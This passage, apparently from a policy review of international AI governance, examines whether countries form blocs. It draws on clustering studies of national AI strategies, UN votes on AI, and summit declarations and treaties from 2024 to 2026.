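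The countries that make this complaint don't share a policy. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable prices. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a proposed UN fund to build skills and capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa also tied its demand for a role in making the rules to Africa's minerals, which it wants to process at home. Stephen Weymouth's theory of techno-blocs fits the last two cases well, because both governments are trying to use a scarce input to gain influence.

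Other countries' restrictions also cause only part of the gap. The World Bank has said that developing countries could make very rapid progress with AI if they dealt with gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. A country with frequent power cuts can't run a large data centre even if Nvidia is willing to sell it the chips. Rich countries can worry about access too, as Macron's speech shows.

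On this evidence, access probably explains what governments complain about better than principles do, but it is less useful for predicting which remedy they will choose. Access also affects how they read the principles. A government without powerful models of its own may see a limit on such models as unfair, while a government that has them may see it as basic safety, and both can cite the same text.

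### Can the overlap last?

Hedging may last only as long as the great powers allow it. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke South Korea's waivers, so Seoul's careful diplomacy depended on decisions in Washington. The State Department's draft letter to Pax Silica's partners is a similar threat. Singh and colleagues accept that great powers can restore hierarchy by using infrastructure as a weapon, although they expect the targeted countries to see little legitimacy in it.

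Tran replies that the United States risks driving South Korea towards China if it pushes too hard. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, so it can't credibly threaten to change sides completely. It can still refuse smaller requests, delay its answers and build up its own industry. A country's freedom to hedge therefore depends on the issue, and is usually greater in rule-making than in advanced chips.

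Documents that point to many partners may also hide dependence on one supplier. A government could sign agreements with the United States, China, India and the EU while all its ministries run on one company's cloud. If that company raised its prices or its home government ordered it to stop, the other agreements wouldn't help much. Turobov and colleagues argue that if ASEAN's members relied entirely on American or Chinese systems for critical infrastructure, the providers would gain leverage over them. But their method counts themes in policy documents, so it can't show how many members are already in that position. Contracts, import records and data on cloud use would be better evidence.

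A different objection is that the "Global South", the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, may itself be a bloc. Gillwald (2026) gives some support for this in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, arguing that many of these countries have long felt subordinate in an international order that Western countries are only now calling unfair. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister invited middle powers to build a better order, and Gillwald asked what these powers could offer the South that BRICS didn't already represent better. In 2025 the BRICS countries issued a common statement on AI governance, in which they warned that a growing number of separate initiatives could worsen existing inequalities.

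Countries that share a grievance partly meet the first test for a bloc, that members resemble one another. Their joint statements go some way towards meeting the second, that members act together. There is little evidence that they meet the third, that members treat outsiders differently. India and the UAE belong to BRICS but signed an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains. India and Brazil also joined the EU, Canada and Australia in a declaration on UN reform in September 2026.

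The Global South also has trouble achieving its aims. South Africa wanted to use its G20 presidency in 2025 to put equality at the centre of digital policy. Gillwald reports that the presidency's AI task force and digital working group ended with weak statements by the chair instead of agreed declarations by ministers. She blames American obstruction and resistance from Western democracies. Her account suggests that countries in the Global South share interests but do not yet have the discipline or power of a bloc.

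### What overlap would look like in the evidence

If countries form overlapping groups, a country's partner on one issue should be a poor guide to its partner on another. Suppose that, out of 40 countries, 20 buy most of their chips from American companies and 20 have European-style privacy laws. If the two choices are unrelated, about ten countries will have made both. The number will be close to 20 if both choices are marks of the same bloc, and close to zero if they are marks of rival blocs. Researchers could repeat this for votes, safety testing, cloud contracts and military policy. They would have to compare countries of similar wealth, since rich countries tend to buy better chips and write longer laws whatever their loyalties.

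If this view is right, most countries would respond to a great power's demand to choose a side by stalling, asking for exemptions or looking for additional suppliers, rather than moving entirely to the other side. Countries with something that both powers need, such as uranium or chip factories, would be able to hold out longer than countries that can offer only a vote. Governments would also keep founding and joining new groups without leaving old ones.

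The view would be hard to defend if the groups' memberships began to match, so that the countries in one chip agreement also voted together, tested models together and excluded the same outsiders. It would also be hard to defend if governments formally stayed in many groups but bought all their advanced AI from one side.

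## Do national AI strategies fall into clusters?

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from AI and how it plans to get it. Most strategies cover research, education, public services and support for companies, and nearly all mention ethics. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published one (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*). Far fewer have passed AI laws, so researchers can use strategies to check across much of the world whether governments resemble one another, which is the first test for a bloc.

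Several teams have tried to sort national AI strategies into clusters. They agree that most strategies cover the same topics, but they disagree about which countries belong together. Germany and Denmark count as similar in one study and different in another, and so do the United States and China. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers turned the texts into numbers.

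### What nearly every strategy contains

Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and territories for documents that dealt only with AI and applied to the whole country. They dropped strategies that they could not obtain or that were not in English, which left 74 national documents. They added three regional strategies, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They first read the texts to list recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread each one to record whether each item was present, copying out the passage that justified every "present".

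Of the 74 national strategies, 71 support national AI research and 68 endorse the ethical use of AI. Building national capacity is included in 61, and 59 include becoming an AI leader. Other elements are much less common. Fewer than 35 strategies include human dignity or diversity among their principles, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Only 23 make human rights a goal, and only 15 mention national security as one.

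Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence within convergence", meaning that governments adopt the same general language but put it into practice differently. The idea comes from 2006 work by Howlett and Rayner on how European countries manage natural resources. Those governments all spoke of sustainability but used quite different policies to pursue it.

The counts imply that at least 45 strategies endorse ethical AI without making human rights a goal. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which ethical language replaces real commitments. The suspicion is fair, but a government may also leave rights out of a plan for research and skills because its courts already protect them. Faveri and Bhasin accept a similar explanation for the omission of national security, which many governments cover in separate strategies.

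Faveri and Bhasin recorded whether a strategy mentions a topic, not how much emphasis it gets, so a strategy with one sentence on privacy gets the same mark as one with a whole chapter. They also did not sort countries into groups, so their totals don't show which countries have similar strategies. The 23 strategies with human-rights goals could all come from democracies or from a wide mix of governments.

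Faveri and Bhasin's claim that strategies have been converging faster since 2020 is less well supported than their counts. They plotted how often each item appeared in each year, but 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017, so the totals rise and fall with the number of documents, a problem they acknowledge. They also treated updated strategies as separate documents, so some countries are counted more than once.

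Faveri and Bhasin also compared the regional strategies with those of the countries in each region. African national strategies matched their regional text most closely, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists used it as a template. The Nordic-Baltic countries shared their region's ethical language but few of its practical plans. In the EU, the Commission and the member states agreed on economic ambitions and regulation, but the Commission put more stress on diversity and inclusion. It's hard to tell who influenced whom in the EU, because the regional plan that Faveri and Bhasin list for it dates from 2025, whereas 46 of the 74 national strategies had appeared by 2021.

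### Measuring the distance between two strategies

To group countries, researchers need to measure how much two texts differ. One common approach starts with a topic model, a program that searches a collection of documents for words that tend to occur together. "Patient", "clinic" and "consent" might form one topic, and "chip", "theory" and "hardware" another. The program represents each topic as a set of probabilities for words and each document as a mixture of topics, so a strategy might be 60% one topic and 40% another. It adjusts the probabilities and the mixtures until they would be likely to produce the words in the documents.

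In the usual version, people still have to choose how many topics the program looks for and interpret each list of words it produces. This version also ignores word order, so it treats "AI must not replace judges" and "judges must not replace AI" as the same text. Researchers were already using topic models when they had only twelve national strategies to compare, according to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025).

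The Hellinger distance then measures how different two mixtures are. If p is a topic's share in one strategy and q is its share in the other, the formula is:

H = √(1 − Σ√(pq))

Σ means that we add the results for all topics. The distance is 0 if the two mixtures are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common.

Suppose a model finds two topics, rights and growth. Country A's strategy is 80% rights and 20% growth, B's is 60% and 40%, and C's is 30% and 70%. For A and B, the sum is √(0.8 × 0.6) + √(0.2 × 0.4), or about 0.976. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.024, whose square root, about 0.16, is the distance between A and B. The same steps give a distance of about 0.22 between B and C. B is nearer to A, so a researcher who wanted two groups would put A and B together.

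A second researcher runs a model that splits growth into research and public services. A's growth passages are all about research, while B's and C's are all about public services. The three mixtures are now (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0, 0.7).

| Pair | Distance with two topics | Distance with three topics |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0.37 | 0.71 |

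B is now grouped with C, although the strategies themselves haven't changed. In the first model, A and B were similar partly because both wrote about growth. In the second, that no longer makes them more similar. Neither researcher has made a mistake. The first model is better for finding out which governments care about growth, and the second for finding out how they hope to achieve it.

Researchers then use another program to join the nearest countries into clusters. It will produce clusters even if the countries are spread out evenly, so finding them proves little by itself. The evidence is stronger if the same clusters appear when someone else uses different documents or a different method.

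### Groups that change from study to study

*A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), an early attempt from the Brookings Institution, rated 34 countries' strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management and public services. It rated the United States high on all six and Canada low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical ratings: Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

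The small number of matches is weak evidence against clusters, because six attributes with three levels each allow 729 profiles. Random ratings of the 34 countries would produce less than one matching pair on average. Denford and colleagues also contrasted Western countries concerned about AI's risks with a China focused on research, but their own ratings put China and Russia in the top group for AI governance, along with Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many governments have since updated their strategies, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

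Singh and colleagues applied topic models to the strategies of 53 countries and the EU, together with documents from six UN-linked bodies. To avoid relying on one arbitrary setting, they ran thousands of models and merged about 2,400 candidate topics into 18. One topic was prominent in the strategies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, Spain and Turkey. The EU and most of its members shared another. The United States, China and Canada each had a topic that no other country shared.

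The EU cluster is much looser than its name suggests. Its main topic is prominent in 30 of the 53 countries, and eleven of those are outside the EU, including India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Uganda. Singh and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest names for the topics, and the name for this one combines digital programmes, economic affairs, climate dialogue and labour-market strategies. Almost any government would write about some of these.

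How similar the American and Chinese strategies look also depends on the level of detail. In Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), Singh writes that both countries have unique strategies, concerned mainly with global dominance, research and scientific expertise. Described this broadly, the two sound alike. The topic model separates them because the Chinese text has more on theory, hardware and unmanned equipment, while the American text has more on benchmarks and testing for bias.

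In an LSE Business Review article republished by Spill, Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers scored the latest AI strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their scoring does not rely on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different vocabulary. They found four groups.

| Group | What its strategies have in common | Some of its members |
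|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | More weight on ethics and rules | France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | More weight on delivering results | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Economic and public-sector themes | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Argentina, Peru |
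| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Little on any of the eight themes | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the familiar American, European and Chinese models are a poor guide to what strategies emphasise. Their evidence supports this, but the groups in their analysis may not mean much. Finland and Malawi are grouped together mainly because their strategies barely discuss the themes the researchers chose. Countries can also be close on one measure and far apart on another. For example, China and Scotland give almost the same weight to practical delivery but differ on how to govern AI.

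The five Latin American countries in this study fall into three clusters. Brazil and Colombia are grouped with the United States, Argentina and Peru with China, and Mexico with Germany. In the topic models, however, all five shared a topic.

Language may explain part of the difference. For the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) translated some foreign-language strategies with Google Translate and similar tools. They found that "axis" was typical of the Latin American topic and traced it to the Spanish *ejes*, which these plans use for broad objectives. A topic model will group texts that share such a word, even if their objectives differ.

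*Unpacking the 'AI wardrobe'* (Singh, 2024) suggests instead that Latin American governments picked up the emphasis on *ejes* from Spain's plan. Singh had noticed several Spanish officials at a 2023 conference with Latin American and Caribbean governments. That makes borrowing plausible, but drafts or correspondence would be better evidence. Even if the governments borrowed the way Spain organised its plan, they may not have borrowed its policies. Faveri and Bhasin can't help settle the question, because they list the strategies of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, among others, as being in Spanish.

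The next table compares some pairs of countries across three of these analyses. For the two topic-model studies, "together" means the countries share a prominent topic. The 2023 column uses only the national plans.

| Pair | Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Singh and colleagues, 2026 | Antoine and Chalmers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and the United Kingdom | Together | Together | Together |
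| United States and China | Together | Apart | Apart |
| Germany and Denmark | Apart | Together | Apart |
| United Kingdom and Denmark | Apart | Together | Together |
| United Kingdom and India | Together | Together | Apart |
| India and China | Apart | Apart | Together |

Every study groups Australia with the United Kingdom, so the results aren't random. The other five pairs were picked because the studies disagree about them, but they include some of the relationships that matter most in arguments about blocs. Even the two studies by largely the same team differ. The 2023 study found a cluster of ten countries with historical ties to Britain. In the 2026 study, nine of those ten shared the "EU" topic, and Canada had a topic to itself.

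### Why the EU holds together in some studies and splits in others

Antoine and Chalmers put EU members in all four of their groups. France and Germany are in the first, Denmark, Italy and Sweden in the second, Estonia and Greece in the third, and Cyprus and Finland in the fourth. Singh and colleagues put nearly all of these countries under one topic.

The "EU" topic is broad, like the single topic of growth in the invented example, so any two governments that write about digital programmes and economic affairs count as similar. Antoine and Chalmers score several of those subjects separately, which lets them detect that France and Germany give more weight to ethics and regulation, while Denmark and Sweden give more to delivery.

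How countries cluster depends less on the number of categories than on where researchers draw the lines between them. Singh and colleagues use 18 topics and Antoine and Chalmers use only eight themes, yet Antoine and Chalmers divide Europe more. The reverse is true for Asia. China, India and Japan look similar under the eight themes because all three stress the economy and public services, but the topic models separate them by finer differences in vocabulary.

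Faveri and Bhasin's method also tends to make the EU look united. If the French and Danish strategies both mention ethics, both are marked "present", however much space each gives it. EU governments may well agree on what a strategy should include but differ on what to prioritize.

The result can also depend on which other documents are in the collection. Singh and colleagues found only one main topic in UNESCO's documents when they analysed them alongside national strategies, but three when they analysed only documents from UN bodies. Adding some health manuals from the World Health Organization could likewise make a country appear to have new partners, even if its strategy stayed the same.

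### Choosing one document for a whole country

Studies also differ in which texts they use to represent a government. Antoine and Chalmers used the most recent strategy, while Faveri and Bhasin included both originals and updates. The 2023 report by Singh and colleagues combined two or three official documents for each of nine countries, including the United States, China, France and Germany. When these studies disagree about France, it may be partly because they used different documents.

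The 2023 report gives the best evidence of how much the choice of documents matters, because the team ran its analysis twice. In the first run, which covered national plans from 54 countries, the United States, China and Japan shared a topic whose leading words included "hardware", "benchmark", "engineering" and "cybersecurity". In the second run, the team added 167 documents from ministries, agencies and commissions, and each of the three countries got its own topic.

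Some of this separation probably reflects the names of institutions. The leading words in the new American topic included "FDA" and "NIST", the US agencies for medicines and technical standards, while the Chinese topic included "municipal" and "municipality". An American regulator that mentions its own agency will use different words from a Chinese city government even if they have the same policy.

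But there may also be a real political difference. Singh thinks the extra documents show more public involvement in policymaking in the United States and Japan, whereas Chinese policy deals mostly with science, security, the economy and talent. "Comment" was another leading word in the American topic, and US agencies do invite public comments on draft rules. This is probably the best evidence in the strategy studies that values divide countries, but it is fairly thin. Fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied encourage public consultation, so some democracies must have left it out.

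Adding documents also changed the EU's position. In the first run, the EU shared a topic with members such as Denmark, Estonia and Hungary. After the team included 28 EU documents, the EU's topic was mainly about liability, compensation and data protection, and no member state was closely associated with it. Members had less reason to write their own documents on these subjects because the EU makes law for all of them, so this result doesn't mean they disagreed with the EU. The team had also collected only five documents each from France and Germany.

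A country can therefore move on Antoine and Chalmers' map without changing its policy. The American legislative proposals of March 2026 would move the United States, but they are shorter than its 2025 strategy and have a narrower purpose, so comparing them with another country's full strategy would be misleading.

Document choice may also have affected a study of the Arab world. Bendob (2026), in *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, compared eleven governments' texts using a fixed list of terms based on an International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness. Nine appeared close together on a map of the results, while Kuwait and Algeria stood apart. Algeria's text was a general digital strategy, which helps to explain why it emphasized digital transformation and covered regulation less. But the type of document can't be the whole explanation, because Lebanon's and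 Morocco's texts were also digital strategies and both landed in the main group. Bendob also notes that the mapping technique illustrates similarities and is not a formal way of finding clusters.

### Strategies as evidence of readings and blocs

A national AI strategy mostly states what a government hopes to do, which may differ from how it interprets a principle in practice. EU members fall into all four of Antoine and Chalmers' groups, even though the same AI Act applies to all of them. If strategies reliably reflected how governments interpret principles, the EU should have been the easiest group to find. The paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of AI rulebooks comes closer to measuring interpretation, but it covers only seven jurisdictions.

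Governments also use national plans partly to present themselves to other countries, which is why Singh and colleagues call the plans "performative". Of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin examined, 59 aim for AI leadership, but most of these governments will not achieve it.

Governments may also lack the means to carry out their strategies. Bendob found that Arab strategies widely endorse ethical principles, but that the eleven countries average only 0.115 on the part of the IMF's index that covers regulation and ethics, compared with a European average of 0.17. Bendob also found that less prepared economies tend to have more ambitious strategies. But Bendob measures ambition by how heavily a text uses a list of terms, so this result may partly reflect governments' familiarity with the vocabulary.

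Strategies are more useful for showing what a government thought worth mentioning at a particular time. If a government dropped human rights from its next strategy, the change would be informative even if its laws stayed the same. Strategies can also help researchers trace how an idea spreads, provided they check the dates and look for signs of contact between countries.

The strategies reveal much less about blocs, since two governments can write similar strategies without cooperating. In Singh and colleagues' 2026 study, Russia and Ukraine share a prominent topic, digitisation and medium-term plans, although Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments might produce similar documents because they work together, copy one another or face the same problems, so the texts don't support Singh's conclusion in Project Syndicate that "something like global cooperation is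 already taking place".

Governments with different strategies can also act together. The ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026 are spread across all four of Antoine and Chalmers' groups. The United States and the United Kingdom are in one, India and Japan in another, South Korea in a third and the United Arab Emirates in the fourth. Having the same priorities in their AI strategies probably doesn't explain why these governments came together. Weymouth's theory of techno-blocs fits better because it predicts that members will differ.

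This is only weak evidence against the view that values divide countries. None of the eight themes directly measures subjects such as surveillance and political speech, where differences should be sharpest if that view is right. No theme covers chips or supply chains either, so a bloc based on hardware could not have shown up. In *Entangled Narratives*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2025) argue that their data challenge theories that rely on geopolitical competition or political systems. That is reasonable for what governments write about AI, but not necessarily for what they sell, share or ban.

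The studies seem to give more support to the idea that countries form overlapping groups. Spain shares topics with both Latin America and the EU, and Sweden with both the EU and Finland. But a topic model describes each text as a mixture of topics, so it would probably find some overlap even if countries formed firm blocs. Antoine and Chalmers' method has the opposite bias, because it assigns each country to only one group and so could not have placed Spain in two. A fairer test would use a method that can produce either result and check whether countries that share a topic also sign the same agreements, after controlling for language and region.

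## Do governments vote and sign declarations as blocs?

Votes and joint declarations are better evidence than national strategies of whether countries act as a group. Since 2024, governments have taken sides on civilian AI in several UN decisions and at a series of summits, but the groupings have rarely been the same twice.

### How to look for a bloc in a list of votes

The usual way to test for a bloc is to compare how often two supposed members vote the same way with how often a member and an outsider do. If the bloc exists, the first figure should be clearly higher.

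Suppose a commentator claims that six countries form a bloc and four others stand outside it. On one resolution, five of the six vote yes and one votes no, while the outsiders split two against two. Of the 15 pairs of members, ten vote the same way, or 67%. Of the 24 pairs of one member and one outsider, 12 vote the same way, or 50%. The 17-point gap is some evidence for a bloc.

Suppose the ten countries also adopt nine resolutions without a vote, and we count each as unanimous. Agreement rises to 97% between members of the group and 95% between members and non-members, so the gap almost disappears, although no country has changed its behaviour. The calculation should therefore exclude texts adopted without a vote. At the UN, adoption without a vote shows only that no government disliked the text enough to ask for one.

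Lopsided votes can mislead in the opposite way. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint a UN scientific panel on AI, two voted against and two abstained. The chance that two voters picked at random agreed is:

(117 × 116 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ (121 × 120) ≈ 93%

A group whose members agreed 93% of the time on that vote would be no more united than a group drawn from a hat.

Declarations are harder to analyse than votes because they offer no way to record a "no". A missing name may mean that a government refused, was never asked or had not yet decided. Many countries seldom take part in the discussions. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

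| Text | Who backed it | Who opposed it, refused or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Nobody on record |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Nobody on record |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China, India, France and Japan | United States and United Kingdom refused |
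| UN vote on the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 countries | United States and Paraguay against; Tunisia and Ukraine abstained |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | No refusal like those in Paris |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission's president at launch | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan and India missing |
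| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom | United States, China, Germany and India missing |
| UN committee vote on AI governance, November 2026 | 79 countries | 57 against, 47 abstained |

### Texts that nobody opposed

The United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly in 2024. The United States drafted the Assembly's first AI resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 21 March, according to *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (Wang, 2026), a repost of a Chinese news report from that day. China was one of its co-sponsors. In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure, which the United States supported.

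Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that international texts regularly present AI's opportunities alongside its risks. The March resolution, for example, describes AI as a way to speed up progress toward the UN's development goals, then warns about improper or malicious use. A government that cares about only the opportunities or only the risks can still support the whole text, which makes agreement easier.

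Governments also find it easy to agree on helping developing countries. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The New Delhi declaration took the same approach. Its signatories favoured secure and trustworthy AI and voluntary ways of sharing AI resources and expertise. The United States signed, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The United States could do both because the declaration did not require it to accept any such governance.

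### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused in Paris

A year earlier, the Paris summit had produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The American government gave no comparable explanation. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned other governments against technology deals with authoritarian regimes.

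Britain and the United States rejected the statement on the same day, but they had different objections. Britain wanted it to cover more, at least on security, while the United States worried about having too many rules. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new American president, but that would show American influence over one ally rather than a bloc, since France, Japan and Canada signed.

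### The vote on the scientific panel

The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years and summarise research on AI, but don't make new rules. The United States asked for the vote on their appointment, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, which also gives the result. Otherwise the Assembly might well have approved the list without a count, as it does with many appointments. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States objected because the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

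Of the 120 other countries that took part in the vote, only Paraguay voted with the United States. Newsday reported that America's European allies were on the other side, along with China and Russia. If countries voted in two camps, democracies against autocracies, those allies would have joined the United States in voting against China and Russia.

The 72 members that did not vote should not be treated as a silent opposition. Small missions miss meetings, and members that owe two years' dues lose their vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter. The official record, the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, notes that the same meeting dealt with arrears under that article.

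The American vote may not have been about AI. In August 2025, at the meeting that created the panel, the United States was also the only country to vote against a text on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The United States often votes alone at the UN, so it will sometimes do so on AI. It still took part in the Geneva dialogue in July, where the panel presented its first report. A White House adviser spoke there and stressed adoption and economic growth.

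### A vote that did split the membership

In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the UN's count of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, and objections from both the United States and the European Union. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. On either count, two voters picked at random would have agreed only about 35% of the time, so a group of countries voting together could stand out clearly.

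There are signs of a bloc. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, none of them a democracy. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian deputy ambassador to the UN, said supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them, and accused Western states of obstruction.

But the draft's content hardly explains the division. It excludes military uses, and one of its 13 points requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, in wording very close to the resolution the United States drafted in 2024. It also supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The American objection is consistent with the February vote. The EU's is harder to explain, because the European Commission had argued in Geneva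 for the kind of independent scientific baseline that the panel provides. Europeans may have disliked other parts of the draft, or been unwilling to give Russia a diplomatic success while it was at war with Ukraine. In the second case, the vote would be evidence of a bloc on Russia more than of one on AI.

The result doesn't fit neatly into the split Mills sees between the Global South, led by China, and the West. China did not draft the text and is not among the co-sponsors Kommersant lists. Fewer than half of those voting supported it, and about a quarter abstained, too many to treat as exceptions within two blocs. The opposition also extended beyond the transatlantic partners. Even if all 27 EU members and the United States voted no, so did 29 other countries.

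### Two calls for safer frontier models

The Call for Control asks for much more than the summit texts do. Its signatories want companies to test their most advanced models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach agreed levels of capability. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 launch signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Another country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

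The 20 countries at launch don't look like any of the blocs usually described. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa, but also Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. Of the ten governments that later signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, only Australia, Singapore and the Emirates were among the 20.

Even the EU was divided. The president of the Commission had signed, but only eight of the 27 member governments signed at launch, and France was not among them. EU countries were still about four times as likely to sign as the UN's other members (30%, compared with 12 of 166, or 7%). This suggests that EU membership matters or that the Nordic organisers asked their neighbours first.

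France soon produced its own text, the Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. Five of the nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the Call for Control. The other four (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) had not been on its launch list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the United States did not.

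The Paris text cites the Call for Control as groundwork, so France, Japan and the United Kingdom are unlikely to have stayed away in September because they rejected the whole idea. It is softer in places, which may have made it easier to sign. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The Paris text doesn't mention a new UN institution. Prestige may also have played a part, since leaders planning their own agreement have less reason to promote someone else's. France was hosting the November meeting, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

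### What a cheap signature can tell us

Most of these texts are not binding, so a government can sign them and change nothing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, made this complaint about the Paris Call, saying it lacks teeth. Natorski quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who had earlier hoped that international forums would let governments "signal sincere commitment" to shared AI development. A signature can only do this if insincere governments would lose something by signing.

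The usual reply is that a refusal is informative because signing requires so little. Suppose half of all governments intend to act on a declaration, and 90% of them sign it, as do 80% of the rest. When a government signs, the probability that it intends to act rises from 50% to about 53%. When a government refuses, the probability changes more, falling to about 33%, because fewer governments refuse than sign.

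This holds only for real refusals. The American and British decisions in Paris qualify, since both governments had seen the text and declined to sign it. Most absences from the Call for Control can't be treated as refusals, because the missing governments gave no reasons and the statement remained open for others to join. Anyone who had counted Britain as an opponent of frontier AI controls in September would have had to reverse that judgement seven weeks later.

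Refusing can also do a government little harm. A president whose supporters dislike the UN may gain more at home from casting the only "no" vote than he loses abroad. The example above also rests on the assumption that a government that refuses is less willing to act, but part of Britain's complaint in Paris was that the statement did too little.

### A treaty with legal force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has produced a text that places more obligations on the countries that join it. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability throughout their life cycle. They must also assess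 the risks, give people harmed by a system a way to complain, and consider whether some uses require a moratorium or a ban.

The convention has two large gaps, one for security and one for private companies. Countries do not have to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, and the convention excludes national defence altogether. The rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but for all other companies, each country chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. During the negotiations, the United States pressed to limit the treaty to public bodies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. Their domestic laws reflect the same disagreement about regulating business, and the compromise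 lets each keep its own approach.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU were among the first to sign the convention, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. A signature shows an intention to join, but the obligations begin only with ratification. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The signatures therefore commit governments to less than they seem to. The United States signed under the Biden administration, whose successor has shown little enthusiasm for international AI rules.

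Almost all the signatories are democracies, as the values view predicts for a text with "democracy" in its title, but much of this pattern comes from who was able to sign. The Council expelled Russia in 2022, and China did not take part in the negotiations. A country in China's position can join only if the Council invites it once the treaty is in force, so China's absence is not a refusal. The absence of individual EU countries means even less, because the EU signed as a whole.

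### Which view fits?

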